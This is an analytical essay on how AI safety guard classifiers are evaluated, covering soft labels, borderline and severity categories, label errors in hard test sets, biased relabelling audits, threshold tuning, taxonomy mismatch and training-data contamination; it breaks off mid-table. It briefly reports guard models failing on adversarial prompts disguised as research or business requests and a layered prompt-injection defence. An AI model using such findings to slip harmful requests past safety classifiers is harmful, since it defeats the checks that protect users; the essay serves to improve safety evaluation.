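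Wróbel and colleagues trained Bielik Guard, the family of Polish classifiers, on soft labels, meaning the share of annotators who put a text in each category. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 texts, or seven to eight ratings per text on average. If 66% called a text hateful, the training loss is lowest when the model's score for hate is 0.66, so the model can learn to give disputed texts middling scores.

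Precision, recall and F1 still require yes-or-no labels and predictions. For testing, Wróbel and colleagues assign a text to a category if at least 60% of its annotators did, but they treat a model score of 0.5 or higher as a flag. A text with four votes out of seven (57%) falls between the two thresholds. A model that reproduced the votes exactly would flag it, and this would count as a false positive. Raising the model's threshold to 0.6 would fix this mismatch, but the small number of ratings would remain a problem. With seven annotators, a text that 60% of all volunteers would call hateful has only a 42% chance of getting the five votes it needs.

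Wróbel and colleagues do not report how well their annotators agreed, because the standard statistics assume that each text has one correct label. The smaller model's F1 was 0.886 for self-harm but only 0.628 for hate, which they attribute partly to the subjectivity of hate speech. Without knowing how often the annotators' votes were split, readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model's mistakes. Publishing the distribution of vote shares would help, without assuming a single correct label.

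### A middle category

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. The Qwen team used models rather than people to identify such content. They divided the training data into two halves and, on each half, trained a stricter model and a looser one by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and any text the two models labelled differently became "controversial". The label therefore marks texts near the models' decision boundary, whether or not their harmfulness depends on context or application.

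The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 for the largest version in strict mode, where controversial prompts count as unsafe, and in loose mode, where they count as safe:

| Prompts | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| HarmBench | 100.0% | 98.5% |
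| WildGuardTest | 88.9% | 85.6% |
| Average | 86.2% | 86.3% |

The changes on ToxicChat and Aegis are about equally large but in opposite directions. The model's mistakes on controversial prompts in one set would largely have been correct under the other set's labels. The two modes differed less on responses, by 6.3 points on one set and by less than two on the other six. The Qwen team suggest that doubtful prompts count as acceptable in some test sets because the main model may answer them safely, while in others they count as prompts to block at the start.

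The published average for this model is 90.0%, higher than either average in the table, because it uses the better mode for each test set. PolyGuard-Qwen, a rival guard model with only one setting, averaged 87.0%, slightly more than Qwen3Guard in either fixed mode. The Qwen team also trained a medium-sized version without the controversial label, which averaged 85.8%, compared with 85.6% in strict mode and 85.1% in loose mode for the version with the label. The benefit of the controversial label therefore comes entirely from being able to choose a mode. An operator who knows which mode suits the service's policy does benefit from that choice, but a tester who chooses after seeing the scores gives the model an advantage that single-setting rivals don't have.

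*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing product, objects that Qwen3Guard's two modes cannot be adjusted continuously or set separately for each category. The objection about categories seems overstated, since Qwen3Guard also names the type of harm, so an operator could block controversial prompts about violence while allowing those about politics. Middle categories mean different things in different datasets. The "Needs Caution" category of Machlovi and colleagues includes medical topics that call for expert advice, and annotators may all agree that these are sensitive but permissible.

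### Severity grades

Annotators can grade how serious the harm is instead of using one middle category. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlexBench, a test set with five grades: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Its strict definition counts everything above benign as harmful, its moderate definition permits low-severity items, and its loose definition permits both low- and moderate-severity items.

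Ding and colleagues tested existing guard models under all three definitions, choosing a new threshold for each. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0% under the strict definition to 67.1% under the loose one. They present this as evidence that such models perform poorly when the policy changes, but much of the fall may instead be due to lower prevalence. Half of the items are benign and the other four grades have equal shares, so prevalence is 50% under the strict definition and 25% under the loose one. This difference alone would lower F1 from 83% to 71% for a classifier with a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 17% under both definitions.

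Prevalence also explains some suspiciously round results. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 66.67% on prompts under the strict definition, and WildGuard had 54.55% on responses under the moderate one. A classifier that flags everything gets exactly these scores when prevalence is 50% and 37.5%, respectively. The thresholds were set to suit F1, and apparently no threshold gave either model a higher F1 than flagging every item.

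The results for responses are better evidence of a mismatch in definitions. Qwen3Guard's F1 on responses rose from 69.2% under the strict definition to 79.5% under the loose one, although the lower prevalence should have pushed it down. Ding and colleagues' own model, FlexGuard, gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100. Its F1 was steadier, at 84.0%, 83.1% and 78.3% on prompts under the three definitions. They trained it with the same grading scheme as the test set, which probably helped.

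Grading how harmful content is takes more judgement than deciding whether it is harmful. On a sample of 1,000 items, the best language model chose the same grade as human annotators for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. Severity is also different from uncertainty about whether content is harmful. A mild insult may plainly break a rule without doing much harm. A chemistry question may be either innocent or very dangerous, so a grade of "moderate" would be inaccurate in both cases.

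### Supplying the policy at run time

Some classifiers read the operator's policy along with the text. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach at Roblox, a gaming platform, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. Content about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children, so no fixed label can be right for both. The operator can change which answer is correct by editing the policy in the prompt, without retraining the model.

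The classifier still has to apply the policy correctly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model's labels were right under all of them. The larger model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%. Because one wrong label makes the whole item count as an error, these figures understate how often the models applied a single policy correctly. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would give about 47%.

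OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons through a policy, and that this reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. Such models are also hard to test, because the test set's labels follow a different policy. For ToxicChat, OpenAI gave its models a short prompt adapted from its internal policies, and the larger model had an F1 of 79.3%. Where that prompt differs from ToxicChat's labelling rules, a model that followed the prompt perfectly would still lose points.

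### Can a policy settle the matter?

Wróbel and colleagues regard safety judgements as a matter of social consensus with no objective truth, and Li and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of legitimate differences. If they are right, it makes little sense to call a classifier's label on a borderline item an error. The obvious reply is that an operator doesn't need a universal truth, because it can count any departure from its own policy as an error.

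An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues supports this reply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), they divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
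| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement among annotators, so that disagreement was not inherent in the posts. A short definition did not reduce the disagreement. Many guard models come with only a sentence or two on each type of harm, and annotators working from such a description may mostly be giving their own opinions.

A detailed policy can also settle how to label dual-use questions, even when the asker's intent is unknown. If an operator allows general safety information about household chemicals, the question about cleaning products is benign under that policy, whoever asks it. A classifier that lets the question through has not made an error, even though someone may misuse the answer.

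The reply is weaker where the policy has gaps. Röttger and colleagues say that guidelines can only approximate a clear ruling on every possible text, and pairs of annotators using their own detailed guidelines still disagreed about 6% of the time. The reply also doesn't help much with a public test set, whose users have many different policies. A low score on Aegis in loose mode matters only to an operator who wants to block what Aegis labels unsafe. Having a policy also doesn't show that the policy is good. If a third of users object to what it permits, the classifier may be working correctly while the operator has a problem. Data like Aroyo and colleagues' can reveal that problem better than any F1 score.

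The practical course for an operator with a particular service in mind is to write more detailed rules and relabel the borderline items under them. In the example of 300 items, suppose the new rules settle 80 of the 100 borderline items and leave 20 in dispute. Of the 80, 50 are labelled harmful, of which the classifier had flagged 40, and 30 are labelled benign, of which it had flagged 8. The range of possible F1 scores, which depends on how the disputed items are labelled, then narrows from 64%–97% to 85%–92%.

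## Label errors and why hard test sets collect them

More detailed rules can settle many borderline items. Other labels are wrong because the annotator misread the text or misapplied a rule, even though the test set's policy is clear about the item. Even when these label errors are rare in a test set, they can account for a large share of a good classifier's apparent mistakes.

### How selection concentrates wrong labels

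Suppose 30 of 1,000 items (3%) have the wrong label, and a classifier judges 95% of items correctly. If there are only two possible labels, the classifier will disagree, on average, with 5% of the 970 correct labels (48.5) and 95% of the 30 wrong ones (28.5). A curator who kept only these disagreements to make a harder test would raise the share of wrong labels from 3% to 37%.

Suppose the curator also requires a second or third classifier to disagree with the label, each equally accurate and with unrelated mistakes:

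| Classifiers that must disagree | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share of kept labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 970 | 30 | 3% |
| One | 48.5 | 28.5 | 37% |
| Two | 2.4 | 27.1 | 92% |
| Three | 0.1 | 25.7 | 99.5% |

Each added classifier multiplies the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones by 19 (95% divided by 5%), so a stricter filter keeps a larger share of mislabeled items and a smaller share of hard, correctly labeled ones.

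Real classifiers share many of their mistakes, which weakens the effect. If the second classifier also fails on half of the 48.5 correctly labelled items that the first misclassified, about 24 remain and the share of wrong labels is 53% instead of 92%. If every classifier misclassifies the same 20 correctly labelled items, which are the ones the curator was looking for, wrong labels can never exceed 60% of what is kept, however many classifiers the curator adds.

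Classifiers can also share the annotators' mistakes, perhaps because they learned from data that similar annotators labelled. If a classifier disagreed with only half of the 30 wrong labels, those 15 would make up 24% of its disagreements. The other 15 would count as correct answers, so a review of the classifier's errors would miss them.

The same arithmetic applies to an unfiltered test set, because listing one classifier's apparent errors is itself a form of filtering. Label errors also make up a larger share of those apparent errors as classifiers improve. A classifier that judges 99% of items correctly would disagree with about 10 correct labels and 30 wrong ones, so three-quarters of its apparent errors would be annotators' mistakes.

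### Images that every classifier gets wrong

The best measurement of this effect comes from image recognition. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ImageNet, a collection of pictures labelled with 1,000 classes of object. Two groups have had people relabel its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could apply any filter to them and count the wrong labels that got through. By the newer relabelling, the results were:

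| Images kept | Share of all images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one standard classifier gets wrong | About 25% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

If the 66 classifiers had made their errors independently, practically every remaining label would have been wrong. In fact 61% were, so the classifiers share many mistakes on correctly labelled images. Even so, only 11% of the remaining images were hard in the way a curator would want, meaning that they had a correct label, showed a single labelled object and were misclassified by all 66 classifiers. Many others showed several objects, and the classifiers had named one that the label omitted.

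Published test sets built in this way vary in how often their labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model failed to recognise at any of 324 zoom settings. Its designers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still have no correct label. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but Guo found errors in only about 10% of its labels, no more than in ImageNet itself. People had reviewed its images after the filtering, and the filter had let the classifier choose among only 200 classes. Guo found that this restriction makes a filter look strict without making it collect more errors. In AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures that had fooled models, annotators disagreed about the official answer less often than in an ordinary set. Its builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid, so human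 review can apparently remove the extra errors that filtering collects, though it did not do so for ImageNet-Hard.

The mechanism should carry over to text, because it depends only on a good classifier disagreeing with a wrong label, but the size of the effect may differ. Guo's curve, fitted on ImageNet, relates a filter's strictness to the share of wrong labels. On two other image sets, it was off by about ten percentage points on average. There is little direct evidence on text. Phang and colleagues found that filtering language tests by model failure tends to keep items on which annotators disagree, but a disputed label is not necessarily wrong. Many harmful-content sets, including WildGuardTest, were not built with this kind of filter. For those sets, the effect matters mainly when someone examines a classifier's errors.

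### The HaloGuard audit

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 disagreements between its HaloGuard guard model and the labels of public English test sets, taken from two rounds of testing. Reviewers compared each item with the company's "constitution", a written policy with 46 parts. They judged 731 labels (51.5%) to be wrong and 648 disagreements (45.6%) to be real mistakes by the guard. They called the other 41 (2.9%) controversial because the constitution did not settle them.

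Label errors accounted for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Together with the totals, these percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms.

This asymmetry changes recall much more than the false positive rate. Before the audit, the smaller HaloGuard missed 9.5% of the items labelled harmful, or 95 in every 1,000. If 73 of those 95 are really benign, removing them from the harmful class leaves 22 misses among 927 items, and recall rises from 90.5% to 97.6%. The published corrected recall is slightly lower, at 96.9%, and F1 rises from 90.9% to 95.3%. *HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that most apparent misses were annotation errors.

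That conclusion depends on which policy is used to judge the labels. The reviewers applied the developer's constitution, not the policies the original annotators had followed. For example, they overturned "harmful" labels on a request to paraphrase "I hate you" twenty times and on a joke about men. A test set that covers offensive language could reasonably count both as harmful. The developers say elsewhere in the paper that HaloGuard scores a bare insult aimed at the chatbot near zero because it contains no harmful request, but ToxicChat defines toxicity more broadly. Some of the 731 "label errors" are therefore probably differences between policies.

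A difference in policy would also explain the asymmetry, which Astroware attributes to cautious annotators labeling doubtful items as harmful. If the constitution is narrower than the test sets' policies, reviewers applying it will judge most missed items harmless and agree that most false alarms are false, even if every annotator followed their test set's policy. Reviewers could distinguish the two explanations by judging the same items under each test set's own policy.

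### What the audit could not find

Even if the constitution were the right standard, a second problem would remain. The reviewers saw only items on which the guard and the label disagreed, so every label they changed turned an error by the guard into a correct answer. They could not find items on which both were wrong.

The effect can be large because agreements far outnumber disagreements. For example, on a set with 1,000 items labelled harmful and 2,000 labelled benign, a guard with HaloGuard's published error rates would have 95 apparent misses and 86 apparent false alarms. The middle column below shows the results after correcting the labels on 77% of the misses and 3% of the false alarms. The last column also assumes that labels are wrong for 5% of the items that both the guard and the annotators called harmful, and for 2% of those that both called benign. These last two rates are invented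 because the audit could not measure them.

| | Published labels | Disagreements corrected | Agreements corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.5% | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| False positive rate | 4.3% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| F1 | 90.9% | 94.5% | 90.2% |

Correcting only the disagreements raises F1 by more than three points. Correcting everything leaves it slightly below where it started. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures a conservative lower bound, because the reviewers did not get to every disagreement and the controversial cases still count as errors. Neither reason makes up for leaving out the agreements, so the true figure could be lower. (The published correction to the false positive rate, from 4.3% to 3.2%, is also larger than the counts above would produce. The published rates may be averages over several test sets, which would explain the gap.)

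Guo's work on ImageNet-Hard includes a real example of the same bias. One way of rescoring accepted the classes that human relabellers had found in each picture but also kept accepting the original label, so it could only help a model. The best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. The other way accepted only what the relabellers had found. The model then gained 26% of its former errors and lost 13% of its former successes, and its accuracy rose by just 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. (The starting points differ because the second method left out pictures that contain none of ImageNet's classes.)

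### An audit that includes agreements

An unbiased audit draws items from both groups at known rates. In the example above, reviewers might read all 181 disagreements and a random 300 of the 2,819 agreements, so that each agreement they read represents about 9.4 items. If nine of the 300 labels are wrong, the estimate for all the agreements is about 85 wrong labels, with a 95% confidence interval from 45 to 158. The interval is wide because errors among agreements are rare, so a precise estimate requires a lot of reading. The audit is better if it samples separately from the items both sides called harmful and the items both called benign, because the two kinds of error affect recall and the false positive rate differently.

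Reviewers should not see the classifier's answer, which could sway them on doubtful items. They should not see the original label either, because when only two answers are possible and the pile contains only items where the classifier and the label disagree, the label reveals the classifier's answer. Hiding the labels and mixing in items where the two agree removes that clue. The reviewers then apply the test set's own policy, with a separate verdict for items that the policy does not settle.

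Reviewers also make mistakes, and an audit can measure these by including control items whose correct label is known. Guo did this on a small scale with one annotator, who saw no model outputs. On the control items, the annotator never rejected a correct label but missed 4 of 14 wrong ones. For the ImageNet-Hard pictures that came from other collections, allowing for such misses raised the estimated share of wrong labels from 41% to 57%, with an interval of 40% to 90%.

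Small samples limit what an audit can rule out. Hu converted the labels of several safety test sets to a common yes-or-no format for Safety-Flag, and the check of that conversion covered 25 items from each of six sets. Even if a reviewer finds no errors in 25 items, the true error rate could be as high as 11%. A check of that size can catch a systematic conversion mistake, but it can't show that the labels are accurate enough to separate two classifiers a few points apart.

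### Relabelling ToxicChat and other text sets

CourtGuard is a moderation system in which one language model argues that a chatbot's response is unsafe, another defends it, and a third decides, with passages from written policies as evidence. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) examined cases where the system's verdicts differed from test-set labels, and changed a label only if three people all agreed with CourtGuard after reviewing its reasoning. This changed 39 of the 270 labels (14.4%) in their ToxicChat sample and 14.7% of those in their sample of BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses.

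The ToxicChat scores changed as follows:

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard (gpt-oss-20b, two rounds of debate) | 72% | 86% | 58% | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B, several judges voting | 74% | 86% | 57% | 73% |
| WildGuard | 66% | 77% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69% | 77% | 49% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 66% | 78% | 32% | 50% |
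| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% | 71% | 4% | 5% |

CourtGuard's accuracy rose by 14 points, so nearly every changed label turned one of its errors into a correct answer. The selection rule would produce this result whether or not the original labels were wrong. CourtGuard's lead in F1 over the voting judges grew from one point to five.

Other classifiers gained too, which suggests that the changes did not merely reflect CourtGuard's peculiarities. WildGuard's gain of 11 points implies that it agreed with the new label on about 34 of the 39 items. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because most of the labels changed from harmful to safe, and a classifier that rarely flags anything benefits from those changes automatically. ShieldGemma 2B gained 7 points even though it had caught only 2% of the harmful items.

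Suleymanov and colleagues say that the changes often reflect different policies and do not imply that the original labels were wrong. ToxicChat's annotators judged the user's message, while CourtGuard classifies the chatbot's response. Some items had no response, so the reviewers changed their labels to safe, even though the user's message may have been as toxic as the annotators said. The 14.4% is not an estimate of ToxicChat's label error rate, because it includes labels that changed due to this difference in policy and leaves out any errors where CourtGuard's output matched the label.

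On BeaverTails, the relabelling raised WildGuard's accuracy from 80% to 89% and that of the same version of CourtGuard from 75% to 89%, which removed WildGuard's lead. Averaged over all eight test sets, CourtGuard's F1 rose from 86% to 90% and WildGuard's from 84% to 88%, so the gap did not change. Suleymanov and colleagues write that removing the noise widened CourtGuard's lead over existing guard models, which is true for Llama Guard 4 but not for WildGuard, the strongest of them.

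Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, avoided the selection problem by relabelling every item. Their test set, GuardZoo, combines 32,460 items from nine existing sets, including ToxicChat, WildGuard's data and AEGIS2.0, under one taxonomy of 15 harm categories. Three language models from different companies labelled each item. All three gave the same safe-or-unsafe label and the same categories to 20,133 items (62%), and Mo and colleagues accepted those labels. Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

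This procedure does not favour one guard the way CourtGuard's audit does, because no guard model's errors determined which items to review. But Mo and colleagues do not report how many labels changed, or how any guard scored on the same items before and after the changes, so GuardZoo can't show how much label errors had distorted earlier scores or rankings. Even with those figures, many of the changes would reflect the new taxonomy rather than mistakes under the old ones.

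### Labels written by language models

Most of GuardZoo's labels come from language models alone, and agreement among models is reassuring only if their mistakes are unrelated. If three models each mislabel about 10% of the items and their mistakes are independent, only about 0.1% of the labels they all agree on are wrong. If instead half of each model's mistakes are on items that all three get wrong, nearly 6% of those labels are wrong, which would be about 1,200 of GuardZoo's 20,133. The human annotators would never see these items because they read only the ones the models disagree on. Choosing models from three companies makes shared mistakes less likely, but the companies train their models on much of the same text.

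Evaluation becomes circular when the labelling model is related to the classifier under test. Suppose a "teacher" model labels a test set and gets 10% of the labels wrong. A classifier that learned to imitate the teacher perfectly would score 100%, though it is right only 90% of the time. An unrelated classifier that is right 95% of the time would score only 86%, because it would agree with the teacher on the 85.5% of items where both are right and the 0.5% where both are wrong. Real classifiers imitate their teachers less perfectly, but any mistake they share with the teacher is still scored as correct.

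Developers often train guard models on labels of this kind. In *Protect* (2025), which describes a guard for business software, a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels in the training data. According to the paper, most of the changes corrected items wrongly marked as violations. The developers also used the teacher's written explanations in training. The relabelling may well have improved the data, but a test labelled by the same teacher could not show whether it had, because the guard would score well for reproducing the teacher's mistakes as well as its corrections.

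The results on GuardZoo are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Without further training, eight guard models scored between 45% and 77% accuracy. After training on one part of GuardZoo, all eight scored between 87% and 89% on another part. Much of the gain must come from learning the new taxonomy, which is legitimate, but some may come from learning the labelling patterns of the three models that labelled the data. The test can't separate the two because its labels came from the same procedure.

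Giving a model even a small role in labeling a test set can bias a comparison that includes that model. WildGuardTest's designers rechecked the labels that GPT-4 disputed, and they also scored GPT-4 on the set. Any label they changed could only help GPT-4's score. They did not recheck the labels that the other classifiers disputed.

One remedy is to have people who haven't seen any model's answers label a random sample of the test set. If a classifier's lead is much smaller on that sample than under the model-written labels, shared mistakes probably account for part of it. The sample also shows how reliable the labelling model is on that kind of item, which can vary a great deal. Guo used two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels, counting a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. This method found 68% of the wrong labels on filtered images from ImageNet,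 but only one of the 14 that the human annotator had identified on ImageNet-A.

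## Comparing classifiers fairly

A comparison of two classifiers on the same correctly labelled items can still favour one of them if only one has been tuned, if the labels follow one classifier's definition of harm, or if the items were in one classifier's training data.

### The same tuning

Górski and colleagues first compared their own classifier, Baszta, with Bielik Guard in a way that gave Baszta a large advantage. They had fitted Baszta's thresholds to part of Gadzi Język, but for Bielik Guard they used the published score, at a threshold of 0.5. Baszta led in macro F1 by 0.699 to 0.619. Bielik Guard is an open model, so they then ran it themselves and fitted its thresholds on the same prompts as Baszta's. In that comparison, Baszta trailed by 0.712 to 0.782.

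They also report Baszta's score at a threshold of 0.5, which completes the picture:

| Thresholds | Baszta | Bielik Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.619 |
| Baszta tuned, Bielik Guard at 0.5 | 0.699 | 0.619 |
| Both tuned | 0.712 | 0.782 |

On this measure, Baszta leads only when it is tuned and Bielik Guard isn't. Tuning raised Bielik Guard's score by about 0.16, twice the lead Baszta first appeared to have. The scores come from slightly different samples of Gadzi Język, so small differences mean little.

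Górski and colleagues still consider the mixed comparison, between their tuned model Baszta and Bielik Guard at its default settings, a legitimate way to show how the models would perform in use. That would be reasonable if Baszta could be deployed with the tuned thresholds, but at those thresholds it flagged every safe text. Even the matched comparison slightly favours Baszta, because Górski and colleagues chose this version of the model partly by its score on Gadzi Język.

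Tuning two classifiers' thresholds on the same data doesn't ensure that they raise similar numbers of false alarms. Górski and colleagues also tuned the thresholds of Bielik Guard and Baszta on a balanced collection, then tested both on HateCheck-PL, a Polish set of hateful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them. Tuning raised Bielik Guard's F1 from 0.527 to 0.767, above Baszta's 0.644, but Bielik Guard flagged 66% of the harmless sentences, compared with 33% for Baszta. Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids this problem.

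A classifier with more than two outputs needs a rule for turning them into a yes or no, and that rule can affect results as much as the choice of threshold. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 classifiers on 79,331 items. They counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which gave the classifier the highest recall of the 14, at 84.0%. Counting the label as safe would have lowered its recall to 46.8%, the tenth highest, and raised its precision from 68.8% to 89.1%, the highest.

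In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found a similar effect in their own system. The system looks for hidden instructions to AI agents and can allow a text, block it or send it to a person for review. Its false positive rate was 11.7% when reviews counted as flags and 1.5% when only blocks did. Adding a language model as a reviewer turned 1,492 reviews into blocks, but none of the published error rates changed when reviews counted as flags.

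### The same definition of harm

If a classifier flags a text for a kind of harm that the test set doesn't cover, the flag counts as a false alarm even when it is correct under the classifier's own policy. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items labeled benign in a test set are requests for copyrighted lyrics. A classifier whose policy forbids such requests flags all 40, along with 20 harmless items. Its measured false positive rate is 6.0%, but it would be 2.1% if the lyrics requests were removed.

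Testers have several ways of reconciling different taxonomies, and most of them favour somebody:

| Method | Whom it favours |
|---|---|
| Count a flag in any category | Broad taxonomies on harmful items, narrow ones on benign items |
| Count only the category that matches the test set | Classifiers that have such a category and report it separately |
| Remove items outside a common list of harms | Narrow taxonomies, which lose nothing for the harms they omit |
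| Give the classifier the test set's policy | Guard models that can read a policy |
| Label the items separately under each classifier's definitions | Nobody in principle, but each score then refers to a different set of harmful items |

The choice between the first two methods made a large difference on HateCheck-PL, which includes sentences with swearing but no hatred. When Górski and colleagues counted only Baszta's hate category, its false positive rate was 33% and its F1 was 0.644. When they counted a flag in any category, the false positive rate rose to 58%, largely because Baszta correctly flagged swearing as vulgar. F1 also rose, to 0.710, because the extra flags caught more of the hateful sentences.

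A classifier has an advantage on a test set whose labels use its own categories. HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish classifier, scored far higher than Baszta on PolyGuard-PL, with an F1 of 0.816 against 0.562. The labels in that set had been converted to Llama Guard's categories, which HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained to output. Górski and colleagues attribute part of the gap to this, but they don't use it to excuse Baszta's high false positive rates on the external test sets.

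Suleymanov and colleagues report a similar advantage for gpt-oss-safeguard. They gave it a policy based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. People had used the same taxonomy to label one of the nine test sets, and on that set the model's accuracy was 91.9%, tied for the highest of any system tested. Its average accuracy on the other eight sets was 82%, below several rivals.

Harsh and colleagues removed items outside a common list of eight harms. From HarmBench, for example, they removed requests about copyright, cybercrime and misinformation, which left 103 of the 400. The list was still much too broad for some of the classifiers. MetaHateBERT, which detects only hate speech, caught 4% of the violent items and 16% of the harmful items overall. Harsh and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise, but a fairer criticism is that MetaHateBERT caught only 20% of the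 hate speech.

Since no mapping is neutral for every classifier, a tester can compare the classifiers under two different mappings and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the ranking depends on the definitions and is weak evidence of which classifier is better at applying its own definitions.

### Data that neither classifier has seen

A classifier that has trained on a test set can remember the answers. Górski and colleagues checked for this by comparing the text of each benchmark with Baszta's training data, ignoring capital letters and spacing:

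| Benchmark | Items | Also in Baszta's training data |
|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 |
| PL-Guard, disguised version | 900 | 765 |
| KLEJ CBD (cyberbullying) | 1,000 | 149 |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 |
| PolyGuard-PL | 1,725 | 0 |
| Gadzi Język | 520 | 0 |

PL-Guard would have been an excellent test because people had labelled it carefully and it includes safe texts, but it had been added to the training data for the same reasons. Baszta's F1 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard was 0.997, and it flagged only 1% of the safe texts. On the four outside sets that Górski and colleagues kept, its F1 was between 0.562 and 0.671 after they removed items that matched the training data. They excluded both versions of PL-Guard from their results.

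Exact matching is a weak test because it misses translations and copies with even one word changed. PolyGuard-PL is a translation of WildGuardTest, so a multilingual guard could have been trained on every item in English without any Polish sentence matching. Górski and colleagues could not inspect the training data of HerBERT-PL-Guard, Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard, so their audit removed Baszta's unfair advantage but left any unfair advantage the other models had.

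When the training data is secret, a tester can write new items and see whether scores fall. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. (The 85.3% that Young also reports is its accuracy on all 1,445.)

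Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a guard that misses many harmful prompts would have lower accuracy on the new set even if it performed as before on each kind. Young's totals are enough to estimate recall separately, but only as ranges, because Young does not report the number of correct answers on the ten new benign prompts.

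| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's recall really did collapse. Llama Guard 3's barely changed, so its 26-point fall in accuracy is almost entirely due to the mix.

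Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts also differed in kind. Many present a harmful aim as research or ordinary business, such as a message from a supposed supplier asking how to get into a company's vendor database. Some guards' policies may allow that question. Difficulty also varied widely among the public prompts. The ten guards together were wrong on 57% of one collection of real jailbreaks, but on only 9% to 28% of the prompts in each JailbreakBench category. A cleaner test of contamination would use new prompts written the same way as the old ones, so that only their novelty differed.

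### What a single ranking leaves out

Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 classifiers by recall, because they consider a missed harmful item worse than a false alarm. Many operators would agree, but this ranking would put a classifier that flags everything first. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Rank by recall | Recall | False positive rate |
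|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1 | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B (NVIDIA) | 2 | 77.3% | 31.2% |
| PoliteGuard | 9 | 58.7% | 53.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 11 | 45.5% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 13 | 24.9% | 7.2% |

PoliteGuard, designed to detect rudeness, flagged harmful items only slightly more often than safe ones. It still ranks above ShieldGemma, which was almost four times as likely to flag a harmful item as a safe one. Ranking by accuracy would put Nemotron Safety first and Qwen3Guard fifth.

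The false positive rates may not apply elsewhere, because all the safe items came from one source, RealToxicityPrompts. Its labels depend on an automatic toxicity score, so some of the "false alarms" may be harmful items that were mislabelled as safe.

The same source supplied 73% of the harmful items, so it largely determines overall recall. Results on the smaller sources can be very different. On 154 requests from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 83% and Qwen3Guard only 55%, although Qwen3Guard ranks higher overall. Qwen3Guard's figure is surprisingly low for a model that caught all 103 HarmBench requests, and could be due to an error in reading its output. But 154 items out of 79,331 are too few to affect the overall result.

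F1 takes some account of false alarms, but an average F1 can still hide large differences. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compared guard models made by their company, Exstill, with four public ones. These are the results for Exstill's larger guard and three of the public models:

| Guard model | Average F1, English prompts | PHTest prompts flagged | Hardest OR-Bench prompts flagged |
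|---|---|---|---|
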